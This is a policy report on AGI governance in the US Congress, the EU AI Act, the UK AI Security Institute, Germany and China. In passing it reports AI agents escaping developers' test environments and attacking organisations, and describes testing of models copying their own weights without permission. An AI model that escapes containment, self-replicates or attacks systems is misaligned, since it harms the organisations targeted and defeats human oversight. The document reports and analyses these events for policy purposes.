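The next Congress will be very different. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Democrats had won 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. The House totals leave out three of the 435 seats. Earlier counts differed because results were still coming in.

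Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Democrats would need four Republican votes. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get them because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have been pushing for action.

The veto is a much higher barrier. Trump said in September that existing law gives the government adequate tools. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin thinks a bill that could win that many votes today would be too weak to be much use.

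Trump might still sign a bill. His accord with the AI companies leaves open the possibility that its four steps will become law, and the FRONTIER Act's audits resemble two of them. He would be more likely to accept a bill that overrode state laws, but most Democrats now want to weaken that provision.

Congress can also attach AI measures to bills that a president would find very hard to veto, such as those that fund the government or the armed forces. It created the Pentagon's AGI committee this way. Wiblin's first choice for such a measure is proper funding for CAISI. Party leaders in the House have backed adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill. The method suits modest provisions better than a whole regulatory system, and opponents of AI regulation can use it too, as Republicans did when they tried to override state AI laws in 2025.

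Hearings do not need the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call company staff to testify under oath about internal tests, the computing power they use and undisclosed accidents. This would give Congress some of the information that the executive order and the September accord let companies choose whether to share.

Democrats first have to decide which committees will do this work. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, would not rule out a special House committee on AI. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position.

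A single committee could build up expertise and save the next large AI bill from having to go through eight others. But special committees often cannot send bills to the floor. If the House set one up without that power, it could hold hearings on AGI while the committees that opposed its creation kept control of the legislation.

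## The European Union's AI Act and the call for an AGI preparedness report

The European Union's AI Act is in force and covers the most capable AI models, though it never mentions AGI. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break the rules on these models. Some researchers also want the Commission to order a full study of how Europe should prepare for AGI.

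### How the Act covers the most capable models

Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. A model that can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions has no single use, so legislators wrote separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

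The Act imposes heavier duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". This class includes models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because that standard rises as the best models improve, the Act can cover AGI without defining it. An AGI put on the European market would fall into this class, but its maker would have the same duties as the makers of today's best chatbots, since the Act has no higher level for a system that matches people at most work.

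Capability is hard to measure before release, so the Act also uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must make that case itself.

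The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). An annex to the Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider, including benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, access to tools and the number of users in the EU. Several of these criteria are close to what people usually mean by AGI, so the annex is nearer to AGI policy than the threshold is.

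Meta published the figures needed to do this calculation for Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Multiplying six by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The model would have crossed the threshold after roughly 4.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the way through training.

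A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so it would have to notify the Commission early. Anyone can download Llama 3.1, but open release does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. Meta has until August 2027 to comply because the model was on the market before the rules began to apply in August 2025.

### Whether training computation still tracks capability

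The threshold rests on the assumption that more computation produces a more capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent gains and that public estimates of the computation involved had usually been too high.

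This weakens the American thresholds more than the European one. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can lead the field yet fall outside California's legal definition of a frontier model. Such a model may still be well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and Kaplan's statement does not imply that a leading Claude model is below it.

The EU's margin will shrink, though. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, estimate that the computation developers need to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10^25 operations today would fall below the threshold in about 19 months. The threshold also excludes computation used after training. Models often answer better when they can reason for longer or make many attempts in parallel, so a company with more chips can get better answers from the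 same model.

The threshold could also eventually cover many ordinary products. Negele and colleagues cite experts who expect the largest training runs to reach 10^29 operations before 2030.

The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an official could only raise it. The Commission can also add individual models that fall below the threshold. Because of these two powers, the threshold is still a reasonable first filter, but it will become a poor one if the Commission relies on it alone. There appears to be no public case yet of the Commission adding a model below the threshold.

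### Duties and the code of practice

Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the models and their hardware against attack, and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave.

The Commission's list of systemic risks includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. This part of the Act counts as AGI policy because it includes a duty to guard against loss of control, even though it does not use the term "AGI".

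The duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter write a risk framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the Commission a report on each model before release. They also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems, within five days, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

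Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with its duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed. Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

As with the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. But here a regulator can reject the company's reasoning.

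### The AI Office and its powers

That regulator is the AI Office, part of the Commission. It can demand documents and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. The Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies do not need permission before release, so this is not licensing, but the Commission has a published legal route for removing a dangerous model, which the American government lacked when it acted against Fable 5.

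The staff is small for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office was adding 38 people, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. Until those are ready, it depends heavily on reports from the companies and the evaluators they choose.

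After passing the Act, the EU amended it with a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The package also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to AGI, did not change.

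### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after gaining its powers. Some went to leading developers and covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic admitted that Claude attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and again on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the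 companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December or possibly in January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, which arrived on 24 November.

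The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Another Commission official took a narrower position, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they take effect if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The preamble supports a broad reading, since it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's duties. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and a court might give more weight to the exemption.

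Under the narrower reading, the Commission could do nothing about an AGI that a company was using only internally until the system had escaped and caused trouble in Europe. Under the broader reading, the company would have to assess risks while it was still building the system. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore decide how useful the Act is as AGI policy.

They may also show how willing the Commission is to confront Washington. Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies with its technology fines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

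Virkkunen is wary of the industry's warnings. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that, when asked about claims that AI might wipe out humanity, she said they could be marketing, but added that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not release it. Gooen suspected officials of the same attitude in 2021, but Virkkunen's officials can now demand the evidence.

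### The case that Europe is unprepared for AGI

The AI Act regulates companies but doesn't tell European governments what to do if AGI arrives. In December 2025, Negele and colleagues argued in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that nobody in Europe had worked that out. The study, from the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This is close to OpenAI's definition but leaves out physical work.

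The first of the study's three assessments is that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. The forecasts Negele and colleagues reviewed disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave roughly a 25% chance of human-level machine intelligence by the early 2030s. In late 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. A 2023 review of formal models gave only about 8% by 2030, with a median date in the 2080s. Negele and colleagues also considered whether a shortage of data, chips, power or money would stop progress before AGI, and found no clear reason to expect a sharp slowdown before 2030.

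The range is therefore a judgement about what is worth planning for, and the study presents it as one. The study covers evidence only up to November 2025, and progress in 2026 makes its words "or even earlier" more important than they seemed then.

Negele and colleagues also conclude that AGI could change the balance of power between countries. A country that automated much of its research and office work might grow much faster than its rivals, and one with large fleets of autonomous weapons might defeat them. Fear of falling behind could push governments into a race, or into sabotaging each other's projects. These arguments concern a situation without precedent, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence on Europe's position today.

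The executive summary of *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study from the Centre for Future Generations, describes Europe's position in AI as poor. European models trail American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the US, and its start-ups attract 6% of global venture funding for AI. Because Europe has no leading laboratories, its officials often rely on outsiders to tell them what the newest models can do. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using it would anger allies.

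Responsibility for AI is also scattered in the EU, across several Commission departments and 27 national governments, and defence and intelligence remain mostly national. In its AI Continent Action Plan of 2025, the Commission anticipated that the next generation of models might bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". Von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in the same year that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. But the plan is mainly about building data centres and spreading the use of AI, and it doesn't cover what governments should do if such a leap happens.

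Much of this evidence concerns competition, which is only part of preparedness. More data centres would improve Europe's standing on most of the study's measures, but they would not directly make Europeans safer from a system that escaped control. They might help indirectly, since a country with its own strong laboratories understands the technology better and has more say in agreements about it.

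### Why the study asks for another report

Negele and colleagues recommend only that von der Leyen order an "AGI Preparedness Report". They want it to resemble the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. A person of similar standing would lead a small expert team, ideally finish within six months, and present the results to the EU's national leaders. The report would address how Europe can profit from AGI without becoming dependent, prepare its societies for rapid change, and help keep the world stable.

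The main reason to start with a report is that Europe could make a serious mistake in either direction. It could spend enormous sums on its own models and still lag, or save the money and lose access to foreign ones. The right choice on data centres depends on the choice on alliances, which depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Governments that disagree about the timing will keep disagreeing about the other two, and an authoritative report could give them common assumptions.

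This is a sound reason to wait on big investments and treaties, which are hard to undo, but not on cheaper measures that would be useful whatever happens. The Centre for Future Generations has effectively conceded this by publishing twenty policy options meant to work in five different futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff. Hiring more evaluators for the AI Office, or agreeing whom to call when an AI agent attacks a hospital network, doesn't require a consensus on when AGI will arrive.

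Speed is the other problem. Draghi's report took about a year, and a year after it appeared he complained that the EU had been slow to act on it. If METR's current trend holds, the length of tasks that models can do would more than triple in the six months that Negele and colleagues allow. A report could still be worth having if governments took the easy steps in the meantime and the team updated its findings, but it would be worse than no report if it became the reason for postponing everything else.

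The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to the recommendation. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the closest thing to a reply, a document dated 15 July 2026 that summarises advice from more than 100 experts on competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI. The document covers some of the same topics as the recommendation, but the AI Office collected the experts' views, and no one of Draghi's standing turned them into a plan for AGI.

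A week earlier the Commission had published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which defines frontier models as the most advanced ones "available or under development". That definition includes unreleased models, which the AI Act may not cover.

### The Dublin meeting

The national leaders whom Negele and colleagues wanted to reach held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. The meeting was informal, and nobody expected major decisions from it, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA, décisif pour les décennies à venir* (2026).

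Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, joined the leaders for a session on competitiveness and urged them to invest faster. Von der Leyen said the EU planned seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres, for around 30 billion euros. She estimated that Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would require at least 500 billion euros, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton took part in a second session, on safety and society. Before the meeting, von der Leyen had listed AI escaping human control among the risks to discuss, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*, and in September she had called for pacing frontier models. Estonia and Finland wanted a common EU procedure for responding to serious AI incidents, which need not wait for a report. The leaders also discussed elections, children's rights, cybersecurity and international cooperation on advanced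 systems, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

The agenda covered sovereignty, social change and international cooperation, which matched the three questions in the proposed AGI report fairly closely. But the leaders seem to have lacked a shared view of how capable AI will become, and by when. Without one, they could treat 500 billion euros for technology and the protection of jobs as separate subjects, although a Europe with AGI might need far more technology funding and a different approach to protecting jobs.

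They will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. They will leave employment to a social summit with unions and employers later that year.

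## Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies

The British government's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest teams of AI model testers anywhere, but no law obliges companies to show it anything. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine AI companies but has few people who can test a model.

### From safety to security

The institute goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the AI Safety Institute that November at the AI summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce started earlier that year with £100 million.

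The AI Security Institute's annual budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's, according to figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with recruiting top technical people to government for less than they could earn in industry. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies.

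In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It was to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and to keep working on loss of control, but not to cover bias or free speech. In a letter about the institute that year, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute therefore studies loss of control, the danger most closely tied to AGI, but has no separate programme or threshold for AGI.

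### Testing by consent

Under voluntary agreements, developers let the institute test models before release, and a company that refuses breaks no law. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns in 2024 about a Politico report that some developers had not given the access they promised at Bletchley Park.

The US government caused a more serious interruption in access in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute also confirmed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Access resumed after 17 days. Testers often get only a few weeks with a model before its launch, so a delay of that length could use up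 most of their time.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident about future tests but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

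### What the tests found

For two years the institute shared its results mainly with officials and the companies themselves, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the time of that report, it had evaluated more than 30 models. Private reporting lets a developer repair a flaw before criminals hear of it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities that the institute found and reported this way. But outsiders could not tell whether the companies had repaired them.

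The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was the first public summary of its model testing. The institute sorts hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them, then counts how many each model completes. On average, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

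The institute also tests whether a model could copy itself without permission, which is more relevant to AGI. It splits this into steps, such as obtaining computing power and moving the model's weights to another machine, and tries them in simplified, controlled settings. Success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The institute thought models would still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world. That judgement needs reassessing because it predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their developers' test environments.

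A later study by the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a government had blocked the release of a closed model because of its hacking ability, it would have gained perhaps half a year before a similar model was free to download.

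The institute's most influential document may be the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), sent to the new prime minister on 29 November 2026. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that AI self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", and that they knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

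### The 2030 scenarios

Another part of the British government had described this problem three years earlier. The Government Office for Science, which brings scientific evidence to ministers, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 as background for the Bletchley summit and published them in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one of them, "AI Disappoints", AI improves little beyond the chatbots of 2023.

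In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", the scenario about highly general systems, a big laboratory launches a service that it calls AGI, and despite some scepticism the evidence seems to support the claim. Businesses find many uses for it and the economy grows. The system has passed the agreed safety checks, but people begin to worry that nobody can evaluate something so capable across all its uses, and that it might be able to get around its safety systems.

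This is unusually direct for a government document, since it treats AGI as something a department might have to cope with within a few years. But the scenarios were only a planning aid. Departments had no duty to use them or publish their conclusions, and it is hard to trace any particular decision to them.

### The missing frontier AI bill

Sunak's government declined to legislate straight away but set conditions for doing so. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* lists them. Ministers would legislate if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and they had found a targeted remedy, if they doubted that all the companies would keep their voluntary promises, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.

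Labour's 2024 election manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). In office, Labour agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI, promised to consult on one shortly, and said it would give the institute a legal footing (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). More than two years after the election, there is still no bill.

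Burnham wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain passes its own law, and has set no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to settle those principles at the G20 summit in November 2027. His business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that compulsory testing would make developers withhold their models from Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) gives another reason for the delay, that the government has struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

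The closest thing to an AI bill is an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government proposed in October. It would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If that description is right, the clause would supply much of what the institute lacks. It is also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position. Asked on 6 December about forcing developers to accept independent tests, he said that losing access to the best models as a result would be "counterproductive", according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Perhaps ministers want the power but hope not to use it. Burnham has conceded that the bill does not fully deal with AI.

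In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. They include the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and block finished models.

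### Superintelligence in Parliament

Individual members of Parliament have gone further than the committees. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to UK security. Under the bill, the government could also monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, and Britain would try to lead an international coalition for a global ban.

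Under Sobel's definition, a court would not have to decide which humans a machine must match, as it would under the Sanders and Casar bill. But the definition is too broad. It could cover a narrow program that only breaks into power stations, because such a program could seriously damage national security, though few people would call it superintelligent. The best hacking models of 2026 might already qualify. A court may never have to apply the definition, because bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Sobel's had none when it was due for its main Commons debate on 13 November.

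Parliament spent more time on the dangers of AI after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Answering questions in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed an emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning model. The government refused, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026), because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That is true of models running abroad, but it is a poor reason not to have the power for models running in British data centres, where a shutdown order might well work.

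### Germany's new institute

Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create its own AI safety and security institute. It began work in Berlin at the end of August, with two existing agencies as its core, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, handles security, meaning the protection of AI systems from attack and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, handles safety, which covers unintended errors such as a medical program missing a tumour.

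The summer's incidents do not fit neatly into this division between the two agencies. When an AI agent gets out of a test and breaks into a company's computers, the agent's developer has made a mistake and the company has suffered a cyberattack, so either agency could claim the case or leave it to the other.

In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) treat the institute's scope, pay and legal form as unsettled. They argue for a GmbH, a limited company, which would have more freedom over salaries than an ordinary agency. Britain's experience suggests this freedom matters, since the British institute owes much of its standing to the people it managed to hire.

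The German institute will assess the opportunities and risks of AI models, advise the federal government and work with foreign partners on common standards. Its published tasks do not mention AGI and give it no power over developers. It needs such power less than the British institute does, because the EU's AI Office already has it. A well-staffed German institute could lend that office some of the evaluators it lacks. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, has nevertheless called for rules on AI agents that go beyond voluntary commitments and for a body to check compliance, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*.

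### Expertise before law

When the government rejected the emergency shutdown power, it promised a "long-term, science-led approach" to the risks of AI, as LBC reported. In practice it has built expertise first and left legislation for later. This approach has some merit, because legislators who cannot test models fall back on crude measures, such as the computation thresholds that better algorithms are already undermining. A testing body may also learn more if companies do not fear it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for keeping the institute technical and independent, and warns against turning it into a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI instead wants the institute to license developers whose models pass certain levels of computation and general intelligence. The Commons business committee's proposal for a separate regulator would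 keep the institute out of enforcement while giving someone the power to act on its findings.

If Britain is to study advanced AI first and regulate it later, it needs a way to decide when regulation should begin, and the Sunak government's conditions for legislating offer a reasonable test. By the institute's own account, current safeguards may not work on much more capable systems. The September interruption showed that voluntary access can stop for reasons outside the companies' control, and Burnham admits that the law now before Parliament leaves gaps. It is still unclear whether ministers have found a targeted remedy. They can reasonably say that experts disagree, although they have had since 2023 to work on it.

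Reynolds's objection about access is stronger, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU and even its best testers cannot work without models to test. But the evidence for it is thin. The White House cut off the institute's access when Britain had no frontier AI law, so holding off on regulation did not protect access. The largest American developers still sell in the EU, where the Commission can order tests and withdraw models. Reynolds also warned against regulating when there is "no one to regulate", but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

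Some of the committee's proposals would pose little threat to access. Requiring developers to report serious incidents, or legally protecting employees who reveal them, asks much less of a developer than handing over an unreleased model, and California already requires both. Narayan's October pledges included a review of how companies might report incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that even this step was only under consideration. She added that it might apply to operators of essential services harmed by AI rather than to AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

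## China's plans for general AI

China's policy on advanced AI affects people far outside the country because anyone can download some of its best models, which are only months behind the leading closed models at hacking. China's national and city governments have published many plans to promote "general" AI, but it is often unclear whether they mean AGI, because the same Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI.

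### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term for general AI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "for general use". Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render the term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It can refer to AGI, but also to an ordinary chatbot that drafts letters and writes software.

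CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, says in one translator's note that it prefers the translation "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers who use the Chinese term usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. How often the term appears is therefore a poor measure of official interest in AGI.

The 2017 national plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, uses the term once, in a list of research topics. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders the phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which few readers would connect with AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates it as "general artificial intelligence" and treats it as an early sign of a state goal. DigiChina's translation fits the context better, since the item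 is one of several on using large amounts of data. The plan also aims for combinations of people and machines whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". That passage is closer to describing AGI, but a search for the term would not find it.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to general AI and to preventing its risks. Heide says no earlier account of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI. Jiang and Feng, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported the Politburo's call as a statement about AGI. The state-run Economic Daily defined general AI as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition doesn't compare AI with people, so supporters of either translation could cite it.

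The city of Beijing published 21 measures on general AI a few weeks later. The English text from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) uses "AGI" throughout, while CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024) translates the title of the same measures with "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". Each translation fits part of the document. The city wanted "AGI technologies" to answer residents' questions and help banks with customer support, which in 2023 can only have meant large language models. But it also promised to support work on the basic theory of AGI, including AI modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting through a physical body.

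The translation matters most for China's current five-year plan, published in March 2026 and covering 2026 to 2030. One sentence encourages new technologies such as AI agents and, in Euclera's EU-funded translation, calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Qian translates the goal as "Artificial General Intelligence" in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. She argues that the drafters meant something beyond today's products, because the next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models".

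Qian's reading is probably right, and the verb "explore" also supports it. By 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for years, so nobody needed to explore how to reach them. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the sentence the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium also thinks "explore" is a hedge, because Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only route to AGI and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

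The plan is bolder in a separate list of scientific goals. Under brain science rather than AI, the list commits China to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The entry has no budget and names no institution to do the work.

### Plans that promote general AI

The Beijing city government's 2023 measures are among the most concrete of these plans. Officials described the shortage of computing power as urgent, and American export controls on chips had probably made it worse. They planned to subsidise computing and pool it through a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre. The city's large-model developers would probably get priority. A data partnership with nine initial members would supply training material, and the city would explore opening more of its own records to developers. The city would also fund research on reasoning and AI agents.

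Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, reports that a companion policy aimed to expand the city's core AI industry by 10% a year, to 300 billion yuan ($42.3 billion) by 2025. These are industrial policy goals. The measures require city departments to offer help, and a company that ignores the measures loses only a subsidy.

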